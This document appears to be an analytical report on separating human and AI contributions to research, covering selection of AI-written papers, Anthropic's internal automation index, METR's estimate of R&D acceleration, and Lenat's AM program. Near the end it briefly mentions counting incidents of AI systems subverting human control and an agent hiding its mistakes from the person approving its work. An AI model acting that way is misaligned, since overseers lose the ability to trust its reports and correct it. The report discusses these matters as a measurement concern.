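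Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had also tackled. The independent method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and the sequential method did so on six. Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization tasks. The elaborate design of such systems therefore explains less of their success than one might expect, although cost limited ShinkaEvolve to one run per mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve did much better than the simple methods on one of the nine problems, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found 593, while both simple methods reached only 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge to start from.

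Changing the problem's formulation made a bigger difference than changing the search method. For one inequality, where a lower bound is better, every method improved the known value only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search more easily and over a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. This further improvement of 0.0039 was about twenty times the gain under the old formulation. A log of the later search would contain no interventions, even though people had made the most valuable change before it began. Credit is also hard to divide, because the new formulation produces no bound without a search.

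Expert advice in the prompt can matter too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes the best known result, advice to use circles of different sizes with the larger ones in the center, and the name of a software package for the calculations. The system found the bound from its original paper in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt containing minimal expert knowledge. Six runs are too few to prove much, because even if the prompt made no difference, four successes would be split this way by chance one time in five. But if two groups test their systems with different prompts, they can't tell whether the better score came from the system or the advice.

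The evaluator mattered when the methods had to design scaffolds for answering math contest questions. Scores varied so much by chance that every automated method picked a scaffold that did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote, which takes the most common of several answers from the model. The researchers then retested promising candidates more thoroughly and changed how they compared them. With those changes, the independent method found a scaffold about as good as a vote over ten answers, even though it generated candidates the same way as before. Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong project likewise depended on people choosing a task that was harder to game.

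An agent can take over some of this preparation. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) describes AutoMath, a public program that looks for open mathematical problems, puts them in a queue and chooses which to attempt. Its developer designed the selection procedure, but nobody has to supply each problem.

The operator can measure the value of a choice made before launch by changing only that choice. Gideoni and colleagues did this with the prompt and the formulation. The dictation engineer could do it by giving the agent access to the whole app instead of only the part where they expected delays. If the agent then finds nothing useful in the same three days, knowing where to look was a large part of the engineer's contribution.

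### The earlier work behind a proof

An agent's background knowledge also comes from people who had no part in the project. In October 2026 OpenAI gave five physicists a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Lausson (2026), in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, reported that the physicists wanted to check the proof's 1,147 pages before releasing it. By 25 November they had finished checking the first submission. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited."

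This finding concerns credit for the proof, not its validity. It also doesn't establish how much OpenAI's staff guided the model. The earlier results count as human guidance if staff put them in the prompt, as with the circle-packing hints, but not if the model knew them from its training. The committee didn't say in its statement which happened, but the original prompt would show it.

In both cases, a reader who doesn't know about the earlier work will overestimate how far the model got by itself. Any measure of the model's progress should start where the previous researchers stopped. Other mathematicians have been more forthcoming about their reliance on earlier work. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who used language models in his work on the equations of fluid flow, attributes much of his success to two earlier researchers.

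### Forty ideas, three submissions, one acceptance

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) presents a system that starts from a broad topic, proposes hypotheses, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The team submitted three of these papers, which the abstract calls "fully autonomous", to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited negative and unexpected results.

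The system proposed about twenty ideas based on the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to ask for more practical applications, which produced about twenty more. The team chose three of these forty or so ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, read the finished manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. Nobody edited the code, results or text of the chosen papers. The account of this process doesn't give the total number of manuscripts, so readers can't work out how often the system produces something worth submitting.

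The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance. The other two scored lower and were not accepted. The successful paper reported that a method for helping neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways had brought no significant benefit. The team inspected the code and found a more serious problem, which was that about 57% of the test data may also have been in the training data.

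Yamada and colleagues note that machine-learning workshops typically accept 60% to 80% of submissions. At 60%, three ordinary human papers would produce at least one acceptance 94% of the time. The AI system met this standard of at least one acceptance after people had picked its best work.

The team says openly that it wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived peer review, and that it left the success rate for later research. The result supports the claim that the system can produce one such paper, but not that it can regularly write acceptable papers without people.

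The paper never entered the scientific record, because the team had agreed with the organizers beforehand to withdraw any submission that was accepted. Researchers have since built tests that do measure a success rate, at least in mathematics. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gave five AI systems one attempt each at ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. About thirty referees graded the answers for correctness, exposition and attribution, without knowing which system had written them. A success rate also needs to include missing answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) compares results from First Proof's previous batch and keeps one problem in a team's total even though the team submitted nothing for it.

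This design prevents a team from running a system many times and submitting the best result, but it doesn't test whether the AI can choose a problem. People chose all ten problems, and they knew that each had a proof of at most 12 pages.

### What forty attempts can do

If each attempt passes with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

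chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each paper a system writes has a probability p = 0.05 of passing, the chance that at least one of 40 passes is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. A system with p = 0.5 has about the same chance with only three attempts (1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%). Either system could lead to the headline "AI-written paper passes peer review". If the announcement omits the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the next paper has a 5% or a 50% chance of passing.

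The formula overstates the benefit of more attempts when they tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose the average success rate is 5% because the system always succeeds on one idea in twenty and never on the others. Forty attempts at one randomly chosen idea would then have only a 5% chance of producing a success. Forty attempts at different ideas would be much more likely to produce one, so researchers should report whether the attempts differed in the idea or only in the random seed.

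The 87% is also only the chance that at least one of the 40 manuscripts is good, and somebody still has to find it. An operator who submits one at random has a 5% chance of acceptance, while one who can always recognize a good manuscript has an 87% chance. In this example, the operator's judgement adds up to 82 percentage points, even though the operator wrote none of the papers.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

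In Feng and colleagues' study of 700 open Erdős problems, mathematicians graded 200 of Aletheia's answers. Only 13 (6.5%) solved the intended problem, close to the 5% in the example above.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the study classified five of the 13 as apparently new solutions and found earlier solutions to the other eight in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four open problems that Aletheia solved by itself. Even by the higher count, mathematicians had to grade 40 answers for every new solution.

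People decide which problems to list as "open", and they can be wrong. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), describe finding published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the online database had not marked as solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, one of which turned out to have been on a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An agent that solves such a problem may have done so without help, but it hasn't extended human knowledge. Each solution counts as new only until somebody finds an earlier one, so further searching can only reduce the number of new solutions.

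A much larger example came in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group represents one solved problem, the model solved about one problem in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each failure took as much computing as a success, the total was closer to 32 hours of such thinking per solved problem. That is still little by the standards of research mathematics, but a forecast of the computing needed for the next 4,000 problems has to use the larger figure.

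### Checking and repair

Computer-checked proofs take less work to verify, but people may still need to confirm that a proof establishes what was announced. On 3 November the Yang–Mills committee was checking whether the definitions in the formal proof, written in the programming language Lean, matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Later that month, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was initially "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. It took five experts several weeks to establish what the AI's proof showed.

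AI can also do some of the checking. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI verifier that examined 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. In each one, it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's models had missed.

The tally depends on what a project does with flawed answers. A project that discards them all will have a low success rate and little human repair work. If mathematicians fix them instead, the success rate will rise, but so will the human contribution. Two projects using the same agent could honestly report very different success rates, and readers can compare them only if both also report their repairs.

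### What to report

The report should define an attempt and count every one, including pilots, restarts and runs the operator abandoned. For The AI Scientist-v2, an attempt could be one of the forty ideas, one complete run or one submitted paper. Only the last definition gives a success rate of one in three. Readers can easily check the count against the numbered launches in the provenance record. A program such as AutoMath can also do some of the counting, since it keeps a registry of the problems it has tried.

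Researchers should report who chose the published result, what they looked at and whether they had settled on the selection rule before seeing the results. A script could apply a rule such as "the run with the highest score on the held-out test", but choosing "the most promising manuscript" takes judgement, and researchers should name the person or model that made that judgement.

Results from the rejected runs belong in the report too. The dictation engineer, for example, started four copies of the agent and published the fastest result. If the copies cut response time by 9%, 11%, 12% and 31%, then "The agent cut response time by 31%" is true of the published run, but the average, about 16%, is a better guide to what one more run would achieve.

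Hours of checking should include the time spent on wrong answers, which were most of the answers in the Erdős study. The report should also describe each repair someone made after the run and give the result before and after it. In the dictation project, the engineer took only a moment to remove an edit that failed on older phones, but leaving it in would have broken the app for some users.

Gideoni and colleagues ask researchers who present an AI discovery to disclose the expert knowledge and the search set-up behind it. The simplest way to do this is to publish the exact prompt, the starting program, the evaluator and a note on which earlier versions failed. The note is easy to forget, but it may be the only sign of the weeks people spent getting the problem into a form the agent could solve.

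### Human scientists select too

Human scientists also get research problems from other people and publish only some of their results. Yamada and colleagues compare their own selection to "a professor reviewing the work of many students" and deciding what is ready to submit. On this view, critics hold AI to a standard that no human researcher meets.

The comparison does answer the objection that selection makes a result worthless, since a theorem is just as true if it was the only success in 4,000 attempts. It also answers the view that an AI discovery must start from nothing, because human discoveries don't. Mathematicians don't choose problems perfectly either. Sawhney and Sellke note that some have wasted considerable effort on Erdős problems that somebody had already solved.

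But the professor in the comparison is part of the research group, and nobody would say that the students had worked without supervision. The professor's judgement is one reason the group's papers get accepted. Selecting the best manuscript is ordinary research practice, but when people on Yamada's team did it, they did part of a job that was credited to the system alone.

A student might finish a few papers in several years, so a professor has little to choose from. An agent can produce forty manuscripts in the time a student takes to write one, which makes it much more likely that one will succeed by luck. Selective publication also misleads readers of human research, but producing manuscripts faster makes the problem worse.

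Yamada and colleagues argue that the team could have avoided even the final selection by sending every manuscript to peer review. That would have replaced the team's judgement with that of workshop reviewers, who are also people. A better test would be to have an AI reviewer rank all the manuscripts and to submit only the top-ranked one for each idea. If those papers did as well as the ones the team chose, the selection wouldn't have needed a person. The team would still have chosen the three ideas, but a similar test could have a model choose those too.

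## Measuring the AI share of research inside a company

A company that develops AI models has thousands of such projects under way at once, and it can't rerun the year without AI to see what the agents contributed. Estimates therefore have to rely on indirect measures, such as how much of the code AI writes, how productive employees feel and how fast the finished models improve. Anthropic has published all three kinds of figures, and in 2026 it let METR, the group whose developers refused to work without AI, examine its internal data.

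### Lines of code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts only lines that Anthropic's software can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's part, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines came from ordinary programs. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

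The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to the same article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but 2024 is the clearer comparison because daily output was flat until the end of that year and then began to climb.

The two figures don't show whether people now write less code than they used to. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. If Claude writes 90%, the rest is only 0.8 times the 2024 amount. One employee said they had last written code about five months earlier, so the code not attributed to Claude may not be mostly human work either.

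Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and says that human code review has become a bottleneck. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose by less than a third. Some of the extra code also does work that people had chosen not to do. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would not have spent four years on them, so the estimate doesn't show that the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time.

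Thomas Kwa's calculation, which turned eight times as much code into 2 to 2.8 times as much research, depends on why engineers write that much more code. They write more when code takes less effort to produce and when extra code is more useful to them. If both effects were large, output would have risen more than eightfold, and if both were small, it would have risen less. The line count therefore fits two explanations equally well. Either Claude speeds up coding by a factor of at least 23 but extra code adds little because other work is the bottleneck, or Claude speeds up coding much less and extra code is very useful. Records of how researchers spend their time would help to tell these apart, because under the first explanation most of their time should have moved away from coding.

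### What employees estimate

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the general claim plausible.

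METR's trials are the main reason for doubt. In the first, in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Using AI made them take 19% longer, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. This shows that skilled programmers can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's fourfold estimate contained the same error, the correct figure would be about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from other people using much better models, and AI probably did save time in METR's 2026 trial.

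Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats the estimate, if correct, as a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. The safety research group therefore wants to know whether Anthropic believes it. The group asks the company to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if the survey was low-effort. It would also like senior figures to estimate a precisely defined quantity, such as how many times faster AI makes a researcher work.

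An earlier staff survey had similar weaknesses. Anthropic's risk reports assess the dangers of its own models, and the February 2026 report used a survey on model use in its argument about automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. The report also drew on internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration, but METR notes that this evidence was not public.

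### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a measure based on individual tasks. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces it along with measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company allocates its computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index:

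1. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It sorted these tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned a level from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy).

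By August, Claude was "leading" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means AL4, at which Claude does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, where AI does large parts of the work but a person makes the decisions. The headline figure depends heavily on the boundary between AL3 and the next level, which Anthropic regards as a matter of judgement. If the judge had moved one in ten of the AL3 tasks up a level, Claude would have been "leading" about 32% of the work.

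The sampling may also favor Claude, because tasks enter the sample when somebody writes about them, and an agent's work leaves a written trace almost by definition. A research manager who drops a project after a hallway conversation may leave none. Interviewing a few teams about the previous week's decisions would show how much the records miss.

The third and fourth steps rely on Claude to judge its own contribution. 박 (2026) explains in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that for an outside check, developers would need a common method, and a third party or another company's model would have to test the judge. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams' access. The evaluators could start by having two people rate a hundred of the categories independently, without seeing Claude's ratings, and calculating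 kappa for all three raters.

The index is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. If the 26% corresponds to 26% of working time, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times, even if Claude's lead had cut the human time on those tasks to zero. Any larger speed-up must come partly from tasks where people still make the decisions.

"A person supervises" can also mean very little. In August, about 30,000 agents were running simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone, according to 박. IT之家 reports that monitoring software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. These safety checks are separate from an engineer's reading of an agent's work, but they indicate how much depends on that engineer.

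The index grades whole tasks, so it doesn't isolate the decisions that people still make within them. Anthropic tested one kind of decision separately, using 129 moments from research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had made a poor choice. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, with access to the session's outcome, then chose between the model's step and the researcher's. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher did badly, and on 127 others, where the researcher's step was already strong, the models won only about 20%. On an equal mix of the two kinds of moment, a model with these scores would win about 42%. The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence that the models are improving at this kind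 of decision, but not that they have overtaken the researchers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures measures whether the company's models are improving faster. METR estimated this directly in *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined hours equalled about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

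The data included scores for models Anthropic had not released, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

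METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its growth rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
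| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. METR is uncertain how far it applies to work without clear answers.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. With unreleased internal models included, the results no longer fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern. The estimate has also risen as Anthropic added models, from at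 least 1.5 in one of its autumn reports on a new model to about 1.7 in another, and then to METR's 1.9.

Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. Scores then depend on the few hardest questions and the faulty ones, which makes the recent pace of improvement harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, and they have done so recently. The best score on Epoch AI's original index also began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, when Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the growing use of reinforcement learning to train them. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress on three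 of four measures, and the change again seemed to come from reasoning models. People can therefore nearly double the pace by finding a better way to train. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of that earlier gain, and the new acceleration is in addition to it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the new acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this guess substantially uncertain.

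The 80% in the guess is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all the research. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI's part in the acceleration, the pace would have been about 1.18. AI's 0.72 is 38% of all current progress. At the ends of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 27% and 51%. These shares are slightly low because they leave out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025. They also assume that the human and AI contributions can be added together, which is wrong when each needs the other.

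Readers can't check the 80% figure themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept and used the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but it notes that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

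METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Some readers have nonetheless assumed that it makes a stronger case than the public evidence, and Mowshowitz thinks METR implies as much. The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of a few well-informed people who had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It deserves more weight than a vendor's claim but less than a measurement that others can repeat.

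METR's interviews are also consistent with the index, which found no fully autonomous work. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". In Lorica's summary, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

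If the pace really has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material.

Her calculation starts from the two ways to make a model more capable. A company can use more computing power in training, or it can find better algorithms, which get the same result from less. The effects multiply, so their growth rates add:

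overall growth = growth in training compute + growth from better algorithms

Suppose training compute and algorithms had each contributed one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must contribute three units, three times their old rate. If algorithms had instead contributed two units out of three, doubling the total to six would require five units from them, or 2.5 times their old rate. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

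Researchers' labor is only one thing that goes into finding algorithms. Their experiments need computing power too. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of finding better algorithms ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute hasn't grown faster than before, effective labor must rise by the square of the improvement, so two to three times the algorithmic progress takes four to nine times the labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally report that their internal models speed them up about twelve times. Cotra finds the match striking, but the staff's figure is again based on self-reports, a kind of evidence that failed in METR's first trial.

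Applying the two formulas to METR's whole range, and leaving out the harder ideas, shows how little the model pins down.

| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Labor speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The formulas also work in reverse, converting a labor speed-up into an overall pace. If the employees' fourfold estimate in March accurately measured the speed-up of their labor, the overall pace would have been 1.5 to 1.7 times the old one. Treating the eightfold increase in code as a labor speed-up gives 1.9 to 2.2, which is close to METR's estimate even though lines of code are a bad measure of labor. Because the square root shrinks large differences, almost any impressive figure from inside the company will look consistent with a pace of about two, so the agreement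 is weak support for the survey or the line count.

Cotra's arithmetic counts against the objection that doubling the pace is a modest effect because the company could have achieved it by hiring. She argues that no amount of hiring would have been enough, since ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one. This conclusion depends on METR's 80% being roughly right. If a new training method caused most of the acceleration, as seems to have happened in 2024, the researchers might not have become much faster.

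### Anthropic's account of its own pace

Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one, which METR also read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

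Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, and with confidence intervals as wide as METR's, nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Cotra explains that the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's part in the work, not faster growth in compute or other inputs. *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

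Anthropic has defended the redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a clearer reason to hide a training method than to hide an estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused, although some estimates might reveal which methods worked. Anthropic has moved toward METR's view of the pace itself. In the week METR published, Anthropic warned in a filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

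Another of Anthropic's figures still lacks an outside check. According to 박, six percent of the compute the company used for AI R&D in one week of July went to safety research. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### OpenAI's figures

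OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar evidence but no overall multiplier. The company announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of research to increase as much as these measures, and says people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

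The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that researchers also had much more computing power. An increase in experiments can't show how much the agents contributed unless somebody separates their effect from that of the extra computing power. Dividing the number of experiments by the computing power available would be a start.

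OpenAI has published one figure that directly measures human help. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Anthropic reports a related measure, with Claude succeeding in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These figures can't be used to compare the two companies, because Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the agent needed no correction, whereas OpenAI counts all successful tasks and reports the share that needed help.

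Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, finishes 40 alone, finishes 45 with help and fails at 15. OpenAI's method would show that 53% of successes needed an intervention, while Anthropic's would show a 40% success rate. A company can avoid confusion by publishing all three counts.

### Measures that would add more

In March 2026 researchers proposed a wider set of metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. One is the capital share of research spending, which is the part spent on computers and other equipment instead of wages. If agents are replacing human labor, this share should rise. It would also rise if the company trained larger models, so the company would need to account separately for the computing power that runs agents and the computing power that trains models.

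Another useful record is how researchers divide their time. This is the one that could show which of the two explanations of Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is right, and a short weekly questionnaire would probably be accurate enough. It would also show whether automation saves time, which the automation index can miss. If an agent takes over a task but its supervisor spends just as long checking the result, the task may still move up to AL4.

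The proposal also includes counts of incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. These help in judging whether the supervision in an AL4 rating is real, though they don't measure AI contribution. A person who approves the work of an agent that hides its mistakes has less control than the rating implies.

None of these metrics replaces a comparison with and without AI. A company could run one each time it finishes a new internal model, by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month early and agreeing in advance on what counts as useful output. Because the teams share code and ideas, some of the benefit would reach the other half, and the measured difference would be too small. The trial would also cover only the step from one model to the next, not the whole contribution of AI. But nobody would have to give up the tools they already had, so it should avoid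 most of the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial.

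## Cases where reported autonomy was challenged, and what the checks found

METR could interview Anthropic's staff and study the company's internal data. People who doubt a claim of autonomy usually have only the published account, sometimes the code, and any traces the system left in public. Their checks may prove that people steered the work, give only grounds for suspicion, or reveal a different fault, such as borrowed code.

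### AM

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, finished AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by the reasons for doing it, and worked on the highest-scoring one. The heuristics that applied to that task could define a new concept, look for examples of an old one, or add tasks to the list.

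One heuristic made AM define a new concept whenever some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how this led to the prime numbers. AM found that some sets of factors were pairs, defined these as a new concept, and then examined which numbers had them. It later restricted addition to primes, found that the sums were the even numbers, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem.

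Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour, along with theorems such as unique factorization. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a draft chapter from his thesis files, says that all the discoveries came from "totally unguided runs". It also reports that AM defined about two hundred new concepts, about two dozen of them significant, and that the best ideas were fully developed only after Lenat had worked on them by hand.

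In *AM* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna had to assess Lenat's program from the published account because he had not released the code. They judged the techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat's thesis described a very simple way of choosing tasks, but they suspected that the real program was more complicated. They also found contradictions in the thesis. They did not show that Lenat had given the program hints, but their criticism still affects how much credit the program should get, because any knowledge he built into it without describing it was human help that readers couldn't see.

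Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown replied in the same journal that year. They attributed most of the objections to misreading, but conceded some inconsistencies and agreed that the code should have been available. The thesis had condensed large pieces of code into short English phrases, leaving out many exceptions. They now realized that even a simple-sounding test such as "not often" contained a good deal of knowledge about mathematics in the way Lenat had programmed it. They also argued that AM worked because mathematics fits Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, so closely that a small change to the code for one mathematical idea often produces another. This defense credited some of AM's success to its designer rather than to the program's search.

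Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and its successor, found more of the designer's influence in AM's biggest step, from set theory to numbers. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists were equal, and AM generalized it into a test for whether they had the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so any list of three items became T T T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and AM never used CANONIZE again.

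A rule that works only once, at the most important moment, looks as if someone wrote it to produce a known answer. Haase's more innocent explanation is that the rule couldn't process the kind of concept it had just produced. Either way, the discovery of numbers was fragile. According to *Evaluating AM*, removing the concept of equality was enough to prevent it, whereas the program reached primes and multiplication by several routes.

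Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, pointed out that Lenat had by then given three explanations of AM's success and failure, none of them rigorously tested. Dietterich suspected that the heuristics hardly mattered, because AM's operations for building concepts generated a space full of interesting mathematics. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already discovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by applying a set of operations by brute force. If Dietterich was right, most of the credit for AM's discoveries belongs to whoever chose the operations.

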